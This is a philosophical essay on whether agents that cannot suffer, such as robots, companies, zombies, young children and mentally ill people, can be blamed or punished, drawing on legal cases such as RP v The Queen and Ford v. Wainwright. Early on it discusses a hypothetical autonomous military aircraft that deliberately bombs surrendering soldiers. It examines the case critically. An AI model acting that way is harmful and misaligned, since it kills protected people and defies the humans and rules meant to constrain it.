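In The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, the philosopher Zac Cogley assumes that military robots will feel no pain and argues that they could still be to blame for what they do. He reasons that a robot working among people will make mistakes, and that fixed rules won't prepare it for everything people do. Human beings learn a great deal from one another's criticism, so a useful robot would have to be able to respond to blame. Cogley calls the state that would make this possible "machine guilt", in which the robot registers that it has done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and revises its view of which actions are acceptable.

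In Cogley's version of Sparrow's case, the aircraft bombs the men with white flags on purpose, because soldiers on its own side had recently accepted a surrender that turned out to be a trick and had taken serious losses. Cogley argues that by blaming the aircraft, people would correctly mark the bombing as wrong and call on the aircraft to acknowledge this. An aircraft with machine guilt could admit the fault and say that it was changing the way it treated white flags. Since blame would serve its ordinary functions, he concludes that the aircraft would deserve it.

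Guilt alone can't make a machine responsible. An email filter may register a mistake and adjust itself when someone moves a message out of the junk folder, but nobody thinks the filter was to blame for hiding the message. Cogley can fairly reply that his robot responds to moral considerations and the filter doesn't, but then the robot's responsibility depends mostly on its moral understanding.

It is also doubtful that Cogley's robot would understand enough. He suggests training it on battlefield recordings and simulations in which people have scored the possible actions for moral correctness. A machine might score well by learning only which actions people mark down, which is roughly the first rung of the ladder. He also expects military robots to have moral abilities only in their own field, much as a program that plays Go can't play chess. If the aircraft had learned to respect white flags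 but saw nothing wrong with bombing men with their hands up, it wouldn't have grasped why surrender matters.

Cogley accepts that treatment that does no harm is not, strictly speaking, punishment, so he proposes something similar, such as disabling the robot in a way that expresses condemnation. This could deter other robots and also teach the offender itself, if it hasn't been destroyed. He considers two reasons why it might matter that the robot isn't hurt. One is that pain helps people improve, but his robot could improve without it. The other is that we enjoy hurting wrongdoers, which he thinks should make us question our reasons for punishing human beings. He adds that engineers might design the robot to learn just from being told it had done wrong, so that nobody would ever need to punish it, even if it deserved it.

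### Deserving to feel guilty

Another reason to want a wrongdoer to feel pain is that he ought to feel bad about what he did. The American philosopher Randolph Clarke has defended a modest version of this idea. He holds that anyone who is to blame for something deserves to feel guilty about it, to the right extent, and that there is some justice in their feeling that way. He doesn't regard guilt as self-punishment. A woman who has lied to a friend finds the thought of the lie painful, but she doesn't set out to hurt herself. In *Reason to Feel Guilty*, Clarke and Rawling argue that whatever makes her blameworthy, such as having lied freely while knowing it was wrong, also gives her a reason to feel guilty, and that having this reason is enough for her to deserve the guilt.

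Clarke thinks people deserve to feel guilty because they are blameworthy, whereas Carlsson thinks being blameworthy consists in deserving to feel guilty. To support this, he compares two men, John and Paul, who have committed similar crimes without any excuse. When other people scold them, John is badly shaken and suffers bouts of guilt, while Paul shrugs it off. If they deserved only a scolding, both got what they deserved, yet Paul seems to have got away with something. Carlsson concludes that they deserve to feel equally guilty. He thinks guilt hurts by nature, whereas a scolding may or may not hurt.

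By that standard, machine guilt doesn't count as guilt. An unfeeling agent may still be blameworthy, though. If it couldn't be, Sparrow's conclusion would follow without any appeal to courts or prisons. But people can deserve things they will never have, as an inventor may deserve a fortune from a company that has gone bankrupt. Carlsson considers Paul, who is seldom bothered by guilt, just as blameworthy as John, and it would be strange if Paul could escape blame altogether by becoming a little more callous. In explaining why some wrongdoers are exempt, Carlsson mentions people who lack the capacity to recognise moral reasons. Because they couldn't see what was wrong with their acts, they don't deserve to feel guilty, whether or not guilt would hurt them.

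Even so, it sounds odd to say that something without feelings deserves a painful feeling. Carlsson holds that if a harm is deserved, it would be good in itself for that harm to occur. We know what this would involve for Paul, who might wake up one night horrified at himself. An unfeeling agent could not have a comparable experience without becoming a very different sort of thing. Someone who explains blame through guilt may therefore have to exempt such an agent from blame or find another sense in which it is blameworthy.

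In the dissertation *The Boundaries of Blameworthiness*, Fazeli (2026) argues that people become less blameworthy as they receive the moral harm they deserve, until eventually they may not be blameworthy at all. This suggests a further puzzle about agents that could be blameworthy but could never receive such harm, since they would presumably remain as blameworthy as they were when they acted.

### Companies, which can pay but cannot feel

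Companies are a good test of these views. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers, and oil leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for five months. BP, which operated the rig, pleaded guilty to manslaughter and has paid more than $42 billion in criminal and civil payments. Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, recalls that everyone in New Orleans was angry but struggled to find a proper target. People boycotted BP petrol stations, but BP had sold them years before, so the boycott mostly hurt the small businesses that owned them.

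One explanation is that there was nobody to blame except particular managers and engineers. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, rejects the general view behind this explanation. Building on his work with Pettit, he gives three conditions for being fit to be held responsible. The agent must be able to make moral judgements about its choices and be guided by them, have reasonable access to the information it needs, and control what it chooses. He takes these conditions to be necessary and sufficient, so an agent that met them would be responsible even if nothing could hurt it. He argues that some companies meet them, and sees no reason in principle why a future robot couldn't.

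Pettit and List also argue that a company can reach a judgement that none of its members shares. Suppose that three directors of a drilling company have agreed to open a well only if the equipment is sound, the crew is trained and the weather is safe. Their opinions are as follows:

| | Equipment sound? | Crew trained? | Weather safe? | Open the well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | No | Yes | Yes | No |
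| Imran | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Peter | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company goes by the majority on each of the three questions, it will open the well, although every director thinks it shouldn't. If the directors vote only on whether to open it, they will refuse, even though a majority accepts each condition for going ahead. Pettit thinks a company that has to keep its decisions consistent over the years will be under great pressure to go by its answers to the separate questions. If the well then exploded, the decision to open it would be the company's in a way that it was not Ruth's, Imran's or Peter's. But a director who foresaw disaster ought to say so, and we could blame her for keeping quiet, so cases in which only the company is to blame may be rare.

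Shoemaker accepts that companies can make decisions for reasons, but doubts that it makes sense to be angry with them. Psychologists have found that apologies, compensation and promises to do better all help an angry person forgive, but that sincere remorse is the best predictor of forgiveness. By remorse, Shoemaker means a painful awareness of how one's action looked and felt to the person wronged. BP could apologise to the rig workers' families and pay them, but it could not feel what they had felt.

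Shoemaker agrees with Smith and Talbert that blame can be a protest, but he thinks an enslaved man's blame would fully achieve its aim only if the slaveholder were horrified at what he had done. Companies can respond to a protest, because it demands only that they change what they do. Shoemaker therefore concludes that they are answerable for their decisions but not accountable in the way that makes anger appropriate. Amy Sepinwall goes further, arguing that a company may be a moral agent but cannot be blameworthy in its own right, because it has no feelings and so cannot feel guilt.

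Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, are more willing to attribute something like guilt to companies. As Shoemaker summarises their argument, the pain of guilt matters in human beings because it makes people notice that they did wrong and act on it. A company can believe that it did wrong, keep its attention on what it did and set about changing its ways. If it does so without the pain, they think it has the moral equivalent of guilt. Cogley makes a similar point about robots.

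Gunnar Björnsson challenges Shoemaker with an imaginary reply from BP to an angry letter. The company shows that it understands the outrage, brings in independent experts, admits that it gave too little thought to safety and holds regular meetings about what it might have done differently. Björnsson asks what more anyone could want. Shoemaker answers that in a human being these would only be signs of remorse. If he doubted a human wrongdoer's sincerity, there would be a fact to discover, but with BP there would be nothing further to find out.

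Shoemaker then weakens his conclusion by conceding that people may really want sincerity, and that remorse may be just the human way of showing it. A company might show sincerity by committing in advance to respond automatically whenever it did wrong, in a way that seriously hurt it in the short term. Companies that did this would bear consequences without feeling them, and Shoemaker thinks they could become accountable to some extent.

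The concession seems right, though the cost would fall on people such as shareholders and employees, including some who joined the company long after the accident. A robot that owned nothing could not make the same gesture.

BP's guilty plea is also awkward for Sparrow, since it shows that courts convict and fine agents that cannot suffer. Shoemaker warns against drawing conclusions about ordinary blame from the law, but Sparrow's argument is about punishment, where the law is hard to ignore. Sparrow could reply that a fine isn't really punishment when a company pays it. Or he could say that it punishes the shareholders, but most of them did nothing wrong, and on his view punishment is only for people who deserve it.

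### The wish to see somebody punished

The philosopher John Danaher expects robots to cause the kind of frustration people felt in New Orleans. According to Cogley, Danaher argues that people are natural retributivists, who want wrongdoers to get what they deserve. When a robot does serious harm, they will want to punish someone. The robot won't seem to deserve punishment, and its makers and users may not deserve it either. Danaher calls this a retribution gap, and one of his fears is that people will respond by punishing scapegoats.

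Cogley suspects that people will be more willing to blame robots than Danaher supposes. In a 2012 study by Peter Kahn and colleagues, a robot called Robovie judged a game in which each participant had to find seven objects. The experimenters made sure everyone found more than seven, but Robovie always insisted that they had found only five. Many participants were visibly annoyed and argued with it. Afterwards, 65 per cent of all participants held Robovie accountable to some degree. Nobody held a vending machine accountable, while most thought a human would be fully accountable.

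The study doesn't show that people would want to punish a robot. Holding it partly accountable for miscounting is very different from wanting it to suffer, and the participants had only lost a game, which is much less serious than losing a relative. The experimenters were also secretly controlling Robovie, although 71 per cent of the participants thought it was operating by itself.

Cogley cites experiments by Kurt Gray, Daniel Wegner and others which suggest that people judge something's ability to act separately from its ability to feel. People tend to see robots as able to act but not to feel, and the more they see something as able to act, the more they think it deserves punishment for doing wrong. If most people think this way, they don't share Sparrow's view that an agent must be able to suffer before anyone can hold it responsible, though they could be mistaken.

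Cogley points out that robots could satisfy people's desire for retribution merely by seeming to have moral abilities. This should alarm anyone who shares Danaher's worry about scapegoats, because a manufacturer whose carelessness had killed someone might welcome the public directing its anger at a robot that looked sorry.

It may be better to leave some of these desires unsatisfied. Danaher suggests that a retribution gap could lead people to take other approaches to punishment more seriously, and Cogley thinks this might be good. A wish to hurt somebody doesn't become a reason to do it just because it is strong. But bereaved people often want something other than revenge. Sparrow says that the families of soldiers killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and why they acted as they did. A machine that could truthfully explain its reasons might give families part of this even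 if it could not suffer. It could not give them remorse if they wanted that too, but imprisoning a human pilot would not guarantee remorse either.

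## Whether either condition can exist without the other

Sparrow imagines a robot pilot that knows exactly what it is doing when it bombs soldiers who have surrendered, but cannot be made to suffer for it. Some philosophers think such an agent is impossible. In their view, something that had never felt pain could not understand what is wrong with causing it, so any agent that met the understanding condition would already have feelings and could presumably suffer for what it did. The opposite question is whether an agent that doesn't understand its acts could bear their consequences.

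### Moral zombies

Philosophers of mind use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one, but has no phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience. A zombie that touches a hot stove will shout and pull its hand away, but it feels no pain. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) denies that such a creature would be a moral agent. She accepts that we can imagine it giving to charity, defending the weak, betraying its friends or killing someone, all without feeling satisfaction or guilt.

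Suppose a zombie is standing on a woman's foot, and she asks it to move because it is hurting her. It moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason, since it has never felt pain. A robot might offer to carry someone's heavy shopping, but for the robot the weight of the bags is an instruction rather than a reason. She thinks an unfeeling machine's values could only be items on a list, perhaps each with a number showing its importance.

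Véliz thinks both moral knowledge and moral motivation depend on feeling. In her view, nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without having felt pain. Following David Hume, she also holds that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally, and that an agent that feels nothing cannot care about anything, including the woman's foot.

Véliz thinks it is enough to have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. This modest requirement makes her claim easier to accept but limits what it can prove. The woman who lost her ability to suffer because of a pharmacist's mistake would presumably remember what pain was like, so she would still have the knowledge. An agent would therefore need to have suffered at some time, but would not need to be able to suffer now. Motivation has to be present when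 the agent acts, but it need not make the agent punishable. We can imagine a creature that felt sympathy for others but wanted so little for itself that no sanction would trouble it.

Véliz doesn't think being able to feel pain is enough either. Psychopaths can feel pain, though she cites evidence that the more callous ones tolerate it better. She suggests that a responsible agent may also need emotions such as compassion and guilt.

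### Accountability and shame

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma describes the usual view that two capacities are necessary and together sufficient for moral agency. The agent must be able to choose freely what to do, and it must know right from wrong. He divides the second capacity into four parts. The agent must have concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible". It must understand basic principles, such as the one against harming people who have done nothing to warrant it. It must recognize the facts that make a principle apply, such as that it is pointing a loaded gun at someone's head. And it must judge clear cases correctly, for example by seeing that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person.

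Himma acknowledges that none of this explicitly mentions consciousness, but he thinks it reasonable to suppose that both capacities require it. He also argues for requiring consciousness more directly, on the grounds that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel things like pride and shame.

Accountability may depend on feeling even if understanding does not. Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, supports a similar claim with the example of a wrongdoer who accepts everything her critic says. She sees that he has good reason to be angry and that she should have acted differently, and she promises to do better, but she feels nothing. Bernáth thinks we would be baffled, and would wonder whether there had been any point in blaming her rather than just explaining what was wrong with the act. If she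 had done something evil, we would stay angry and want her to feel worse.

The example makes it plausible that blame is partly a demand for shame. But it also makes it harder to believe that understanding and feeling always go together, because the woman is strange in that she understands so much but feels so little. Bernáth argues elsewhere in the paper that an unconscious care robot could follow the rules of good care without understanding why they matter, whereas people know from experience how much suffering rudeness and indifference can cause. He can consistently hold both views, since the woman may have felt much more on other occasions. In that case, though, her understanding depends on what she felt in the past, not on whether blame can hurt her now.

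### Knowing about pain without feeling it

Semler argues that a being that had never felt anything could be morally responsible. She accepts that it would need access consciousness, which means having information available for use in memory and reasoning, but a philosophical zombie has that. Levy thinks access consciousness is the only kind of consciousness that matters for responsibility. Madva (2019) challenges this view in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*.

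Semler considers four capacities that a moral agent needs: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding them. Intentional action requires beliefs and desires, but many of these don't feel like anything. A woman who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, though she may never have noticed that belief.

Pain is probably the most difficult concept for Semler's view. She argues that people have two ways of thinking about it, one that comes from being in pain and one they use when somebody else is in pain. An agent that had only the second could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing it is bad, and how it affects the way they act. It would lack only the knowledge of how pain feels. Semler thinks it would still know enough to work out its obligations and how to meet them. She compares this to the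 concept of sandpaper, which a person can have without having felt how rough it is.

Raffaele Rodogno compares moral wrongness with the colour red. A blind woman could identify red things with a device that measures light, but he thinks she could not grasp how colours are connected with moods, because the connection depends on how the colours look. In the same way, he thinks, someone without moral emotions would miss part of what "wrong" means. Semler replies that the blind woman may miss something but surely has the concept of red, and that she can also learn that blue makes people feel calm and why it does.

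Moral understanding requires more than concepts, but Semler points out that none of Hills's six abilities requires feeling. Elisa Aaltola thinks that morality requires affective empathy (sharing another person's feelings), as opposed to cognitive empathy (working out what those feelings are). Her evidence is that psychopaths are good at the cognitive kind and bad at the affective kind, while autistic people are the other way round. Semler answers that psychopaths may understand morality perfectly well but ignore it, or may have other defects that explain their behaviour. Aaltola's argument is weak because the evidence about what psychopaths understand is unclear.

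Véliz's claim that an agent needs at least a little experience of its own to build on is harder to answer. Semler doubts that this little experience is what makes understanding possible. If a woman who had known only ordinary sadness claimed on that basis to understand severe depression, a depressed friend could fairly object. People also understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though they cannot imagine what its suffering is like.

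As Semler admits, everyone in these examples has felt something. Perhaps we think it wrong to hurt an octopus only because we assume that its pain is at least unpleasant, like ours. If so, our own experience does matter. She responds by asking her opponents why knowing that pain is bad is not enough without having felt it, and how a slight acquaintance with pain helps anyone understand the rest of morality. Having felt a little pain doesn't seem to teach a person much about why it is wrong to rig an election, for example.

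Véliz might say that an agent that had never felt anything would have to rely on others' word that pain is bad, much as Eleanor relied on Mary's word about eating meat. But a nurse who felt nothing, yet could tell which patients most needed relief and when to give a child an injection even if the child cried, would not have Eleanor's trouble with new cases.

The nurse would also need a motive to help. Semler points out that most philosophers reject the idea that people act only for their own pleasure. If a person can help someone because it is right, regardless of how she expects to feel, then an unfeeling agent might be able to as well. It might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, because getting what it wanted would never feel good.

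This reply is insufficient on its own. A woman who gives blood may expect no pleasure from it and still act out of feeling for the patients. Semler also needs her claim that a desire is defined by how it combines with beliefs to produce action, rather than by how it feels. As she notes, this popular modern theory of desire is also called Humean, so both sides can claim Hume. Véliz regards talk of a machine's "drives" as just a manner of speaking.

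### What each side has to give up

The dispute about understanding comes down to three claims, which cannot all be true:

1. An agent understands why an act is wrong if it can recognise the reasons against it, explain them and be guided by them, in new cases as well as familiar ones.
2. An agent that had never felt anything could do all of that.
3. No agent can understand why it is wrong to hurt someone unless it has some experience of pain itself.

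Semler gives up the claim that understanding requires experience of pain. Véliz has to give up one of the other claims, and which one depends on whether she is talking about machines or zombies. She doubts that machines will ever match human moral judgement. A machine programmed not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children, and if its programmers added an exception for vaccinations, it would go wrong somewhere else. This is a prediction about engineering that engineers might prove false. But a zombie by definition behaves exactly as a human would, so it would vaccinate the child and give a good explanation. To deny that it understands, Véliz has to say either that recognising, explaining and following moral reasons is not enough for understanding, or that the zombie only seems to do these things.

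If two nurses made the same decisions for the same stated reasons for forty years, but one of them had never felt anything, many people would still think she had missed the point of the job. But if she then deliberately withheld a patient's painkillers, the argument from fairness would give her no defence, since it is hard to name anything she needed to know and didn't. Semler's argument about responsibility seems stronger, although she concedes that it is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness.

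If Semler is right, an unfeeling agent that could choose freely and knew right from wrong would have both of the capacities that Himma treats as sufficient for moral agency. He would have to call it accountable or add the ability to feel shame as a condition. Semler has to deny that an agent must be able to feel guilt to be fit for blame. She accepts that this will not convince people who, like Strawson and Shoemaker, put emotions at the centre of responsibility.

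Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, still gives feeling an important place. She considers a mechanic who unjustly puts a customer at the bottom of the queue, and a military commander who wrongly sends a soldier into a very risky battle without reinforcements. If the mechanic could feel nothing, the customer might still be content with compensation. But we expect a commander to live with such a decision, and at the very least to feel bad about it. On Semler's view, an unfeeling commander would be responsible, but nobody could hold it responsible in the way the case calls for. She takes this as a reason to prefer a human commander. Feeling is then a qualification for certain jobs, as ethical sophistication is, rather than a condition of being responsible.

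### Child soldiers

Sparrow also argues that the ability to bear consequences requires understanding. He thinks child soldiers are not fit objects of punishment because they cannot understand the full moral dimensions of what they do, and so cannot understand the connection between their punishment and their crime.

Suppose a nine-year-old soldier has shot a farmer, and the army that captures him locks him up. He hates being locked up, so he is able to suffer from the sanction. He may also understand that he is locked up because he fired. But he may not see that he wronged the farmer. If his officers praised him for earlier killings, he might conclude that his captors simply have different rules.

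Sparrow is right about this boy if the purpose of punishment is to tell an offender that he did wrong, or to make him repent. To the boy, prison is just an unpleasant thing that happens to people who break the new rules. But deterring him requires only that he connect breaking a rule with an unpleasant result, which he can already do. If the guards tell him that anyone who touches a rifle will go without supper, he will probably leave the rifles alone.

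Paying damages requires even less understanding. Suppose the boy has inherited a house. Someone could sell it and give the money to the farmer's widow without his ever knowing. That might be unfair to him, but she would have the money. He would need moral understanding only to make amends himself, because he would have to see that he owed her something and that money was only part of it.

The shooting of the farmer was more than a misfortune, even though the boy soldier's understanding was limited. Semler argues that a child who can act intentionally and has some moral concepts can do wrong before she is accountable for it. When adults say that a girl was wrong to punch her classmate, they are not just trying to teach her, because they also say it when she isn't there. So it may well make sense to tell the boy that he did wrong, even if imprisoning him is a bad way to do it.

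### Where the four cases fall

Of the four ways of bearing consequences, only living with what one did always requires moral understanding. An agent can lose something to a sanction, suffer from the loss or repair the harm without understanding what it did. To live with a wrong, an agent has to know that it did the harm and understand why it mattered to the person it harmed. Victor remembers taking the widow's savings, but he does not live with the wrong in this sense because it means nothing to him. Guilt and sincere apology also require moral understanding, but people can suffer and repair harm in many other ways.

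The table below uses suffering from a sanction as its test of bearing consequences because this way of bearing them is the most closely tied to the dispute about feeling.

| | Can suffer from a sanction | Cannot suffer from a sanction |
|---|---|---|
| **Understands enough about right and wrong** | Psychopath (understanding disputed) | Company (understanding disputed) |
| **Does not understand enough** | Young child | AI system (both disputed) |

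Even if List is right that some companies make moral judgements, this may not prove that understanding can exist without feeling. Semler notes that a company has conscious members, and Véliz could reply that any understanding the company has comes from them.

Present-day AI systems have no conscious members, but people disagree about whether they understand anything and whether they feel anything. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that the systems of that time lacked genuine agency, without ruling out limited moral agency in later systems without consciousness. People also disagree about whether a machine would have to feel something for a sanction to make it worse off. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites an argument by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini that certain AI systems may have well-being without phenomenal consciousness. If so, a sanction could make such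 a system worse off even though it felt nothing.

If the test for bearing consequences were the ability to pay, the results for the child and the company would reverse, because a company has assets and a young child usually has none. The psychopath and the company would then meet both conditions, provided the disputes about whether they understand enough were settled in their favor, and the child and the AI system would meet neither. Anyone who thought of bearing consequences mainly as paying for damage could easily get the impression that the two conditions always go together.

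## How childhood and the law separate the two conditions

Children meet the two conditions gradually, and they understand that some acts are wrong years before any court would hold them responsible. In the 1970s, the American psychologist Elliot Turiel worked with children to develop the test for distinguishing moral rules from conventions that James Blair later gave to psychopaths. Judith Smetana used it with nursery children aged about two and a half to five. In a study published in 1981, she showed them pictures of misdeeds such as hitting another child and not putting a toy away. The children judged the hitting more serious and more deserving of punishment, and they were more likely to say that leaving the toy out would be all right if there were no rule against it. So the boy who broke his neighbour's window at five had probably reached the second rung of the ladder some time before.

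Expecting to feel bad about a wrong seems to come later. In 1988 Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian told children about a child who steals another child's sweets. Most four-year-olds knew that stealing was wrong but thought the thief would feel good, because he had the sweets. Most eight-year-olds thought he would feel bad. A child's answer about someone in a story is only indirect evidence of how she would feel herself, and small children can be upset at having hurt a friend. But most of the four-year-olds apparently didn't expect guilt to normally follow a wrong.

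Teenagers develop unevenly too. In 2019 Grace Icenogle and colleagues published tests of more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Such studies have found what *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* describes as a "maturity gap". On average, people reason as well as adults by about 16, but their self-control, attention to the future and resistance to pressure from friends keep improving into their twenties.

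These are averages from comparing people of different ages, not from following the same people as they grew up. The reasoning tests measured abilities such as memory and logic, and a 16-year-old could do well on those and still be slow to see why a promise matters. Self-control, which is neither of the two conditions, develops last. A boy of 17 who throws a stone because his friends are egging him on may know whose window it is and why that matters, and he may have a Saturday job that would pay for the glass, but he has less self-control than an adult.

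### The dignity of risk

People who aren't yet ready to bear the consequences of their actions may need to face some of them to become ready. Robert Perske, an American campaigner for people with intellectual disabilities, wrote about "the dignity of risk" in 1972. He argued that families and staff who protected these people from every danger also denied them a normal life and the chance to develop. Suppose a woman with Down's syndrome wants to take the bus to work by herself. She may miss her stop, get cold and arrive late. If her parents drive her every day, they spare her this, but she won't learn that she can ask the driver for help.

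Many parents act on the same idea. The father who paid the glazier might also take a pound from his son's pocket money and take him next door to apologise. At five, the boy has only a vague notion of what he owes the neighbour, but he may learn something from watching her sweep up the glass. Sparrow thought punishment was wasted on child soldiers because they didn't understand enough. In the boy's case, a small consequence comes first and helps to produce the understanding.

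This works only if the learner can recover from the consequence. In Chicago, young offenders come before strict or lenient judges more or less by chance. The economists Anna Aizer and Joseph Doyle used this to study the effects of custody, and reported in 2015 that locking teenagers up made them less likely to finish school and more likely to go to prison as adults. Their finding gives little support to the hope that custody will teach young people to face what they have done.

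Other people may also have to bear part of the risk. Missing a bus mostly hurts the woman who misses it, but the boy's stone could have hit his neighbour. German parents must pay for damage their child does unless they supervised him properly or the damage would have happened anyway. Fischer (2025), in *Billigkeitshaftung nach § 829 BGB*, explains that courts don't usually expect parents to watch a child constantly, because moving about freely for a while is part of growing up. He suggests that parents might even point to other, perfectly supervised children who did the same damage as evidence that better supervision would have made no difference. If the boy's parents had been careful enough, the neighbour might have to pay for the new window herself and so bear part of the cost of his learning.

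### Seriously wrong or merely naughty

In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten shot and killed the prime minister's private secretary, apparently mistaking him for the prime minister. M'Naghten believed the prime minister's party was persecuting him, and a jury acquitted him because he was insane. After a public outcry, the House of Lords asked the senior judges to state the law, and their answer is still the basis of the insanity defence in many countries. The defence applies if, because of a disease of the mind, the defendant did not know what he was doing or did not know that it was wrong.

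Brink objects that the rule covers only failures of knowledge, although a person may know that an act is wrong and be too disordered to hold back from it. The rule's timing is less controversial. It applies to the defendant's state of mind when he acted, so recovering or falling ill the next morning makes no difference to whether he has the defence. Whether punishment would hurt him is also irrelevant. M'Naghten himself lost his liberty despite the verdict that he was not responsible, and spent the rest of his life in asylums.

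The common law presumes that children are *doli incapax*, or "incapable of wrong". Traditionally, a child under 7 could not be responsible for a crime, a child from 7 to 13 was presumed not responsible unless the prosecution proved otherwise, and a child of 14 or older was presumed responsible (Morse, 2020, *Against the Received Wisdom*). The Independent's *Man who raped 6-year-old brother when he was 11 has conviction quashed* notes that Britain abolished the presumption in 1998. It survived in Australia, though the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Proving the criminal responsibility of children* explains that several parts of the country replaced it with a statute.

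The case The Independent reported is the High Court of Australia's *RP v The Queen* (2016). When RP was about eleven and a half, he sexually assaulted his six-year-old brother. He used force, covered his brother's mouth, stopped when he heard an adult come home, and told his brother to say nothing. The trial judge concluded from this that RP knew his actions were seriously wrong, and an appeal court agreed, but the High Court acquitted him.

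The prosecution had to prove that RP knew the act was seriously wrong morally, not just naughty, and the act alone was not enough proof, however obviously wrong it was. The judges thought his secrecy was weaker evidence than it seemed, because very young children hide things they know are naughty. They also would not assume that a boy of that age understands how wrong it is to hurt and distress a younger brother. RP had very low intelligence, and the prosecution had offered no evidence about his progress at school or his home life. The only reports on his abilities dated from when he was 17 and 18.

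One of the judges, Stephen Gageler, accepted that RP expected some form of punishment if anyone found out, but had a reasonable doubt about whether RP understood that the act was seriously wrong by adult standards. RP's ability to foresee punishment, and presumably to suffer from it, was not enough to convict him without proof that he had this understanding.

The court also treated understanding as something a child can have about one kind of act and not another. It said that a child will probably understand theft sooner than fraud or fare-dodging, because he has possessions of his own. Similarly, the slaveholder sees why he must keep a promise to another slaveholder but sees nothing wrong with slavery.

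Glanville Williams, a law professor, had complained in the 1950s that under this presumption, "the more warped the child's moral standards, the safer he is" from correction. The court answered that correction here included being put on an offender register, for an offence with a maximum sentence of 25 years. This is a good reason not to convict a child lightly, but it doesn't remove the paradox. A better answer might be that a child with warped standards can get help, and if necessary supervision, without being found guilty. Much the same would be true of JoJo, the dictator's son, if he really couldn't see that torture was wrong.

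JoJo's critics complained that his story showed only that he did not know his actions were wrong, not that he was unable to know it. Australian law differs by state on whether knowledge or capacity matters. In New South Wales the High Court required proof of what the child knew, while Queensland's statute concerns the child's capacity to know that he ought not to do the act. Bar News' *Capacity to know that the act was morally wrong* (2023) discusses a later High Court case about the Queensland statute. Capacity seems the better test of fitness for responsibility. A bright 13-year-old who had never thought about who bears the cost of fare-dodging may deserve some allowance for his ignorance, but he is still capable of responsibility.

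### Understanding a punishment

A person may understand what he is doing when he kills someone, then lose his mind while awaiting execution. In *Ford v. Wainwright* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishments forbids executing a prisoner who is insane. Justice Lewis Powell suggested testing whether the prisoner is aware of the punishment he is about to suffer and the reason for it.

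Awareness turned out to be ambiguous. Scott Panetti, who had a severe mental illness, murdered his wife's parents in Texas. He knew the state said it would execute him for the murders, but he thought its real aim was to stop him preaching. In *Panetti v. Quarterman* (2007), the court held that a prisoner must be able to reach a rational understanding of the official reason for his execution, and that knowing the reason is not sufficient.

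Vernon Madison shot and killed a policeman in Alabama in 1985. After several strokes he had dementia and said he could not remember the killing. In *Madison v. Alabama* (2019), the court held that forgetting the crime does not by itself prevent an execution. Justice Elena Kagan pointed out that people can understand the Civil War without remembering it. But dementia would protect a prisoner, just as a delusion like Panetti's might, if it left him unable to understand why the state wanted to execute him.

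These cases concern something closer to living with what one did than to merely suffering for it, because the prisoner must be able to connect the penalty with the crime. But the connection can be fairly limited. Madison would not have had to be sorry for the killing or feel that it was his, any more than the driver who woke in hospital felt that the crash was hers. Victor, the swindler with no moral sense, could probably meet this standard, since he could easily follow the state's reasoning even if it did not move him.

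The judges in *Ford* doubted that executing someone who had no idea why it was happening had any retributive value. This suggests a further condition to add to Sparrow's view that punishment must make its object suffer. A terrified prisoner who thinks he is dying for his sermons suffers a great deal, but if the purpose is to give him what he deserves for the murders, his suffering doesn't seem to achieve it unless he understands what it is for.

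A prisoner who fails the test is still guilty of the murder and still considered responsible for it, and the state may execute him if he recovers. The rule applies only to executions, so it would not free the man with dementia who begs every night to go home. His case seems to call for a similar rule. If he can no longer understand why he is in prison, the main argument for keeping him there is that he might hurt someone, and a secure nursing home could manage that risk.

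### Paying without understanding

In the English case *Morriss v Marsden* (1952), a hotel manager sued a man with schizophrenia who had attacked him. The judge found that the attacker knew what he was doing but not that it was wrong. Under the M'Naghten rule, that would have been a defence to a criminal charge, but it was no defence to the manager's claim, and the attacker had to pay damages.

American courts have also generally made mentally ill adults pay for the harm they do. They are more lenient with children, whose carelessness they usually judge by what could be expected of a child of the same age. If children get this allowance because they can't help their age, it is odd to deny it to adults who can't help being ill. Courts have held these adults liable partly because they worried that defendants would pretend to be insane. They have also thought that relatives who hoped to inherit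 would watch a mentally ill person more closely if paying for his mistakes could use up his fortune. And when one of two innocent people has to bear a loss, courts have thought it fairer that the one who caused it should, which is close to Honoré's idea of outcome responsibility.

None of these reasons implies that the sick person was to blame. In *Dunnage v Randall* (2015), the English Court of Appeal held that a man with paranoid schizophrenia had been negligent when he set fire to himself with petrol and badly burned his nephew, although his illness had driven him to it. He had died in the fire, so the claim was in effect against his household insurers. He could not bear the consequences of what he had done, which is a clear sign that the judgment was meant to compensate the nephew.

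German law starts with more lenient rules. According to the translation in LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)*, a child under seven is not responsible for damage he causes. A child from seven to nine is not responsible for damage he causes in an accident with a car or a train, unless he meant to cause it. Otherwise, anyone under 18 is free of responsibility if he lacked "the insight required to recognise his responsibility" when he acted. A similar rule covers people whose mental illness prevented them from exercising their will freely. So far, these rules roughly make understanding a condition for owing money, with some allowance for control.

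But section 829 contains an exception. Someone whom these rules protect must still pay if all of the following are true:

1. The victim cannot get the money from a person who had a duty to supervise him, such as a parent.
2. Fairness requires payment in the circumstances, including those of the people involved.
3. Paying would leave him enough for a reasonable living and for anyone he has a legal duty to support.

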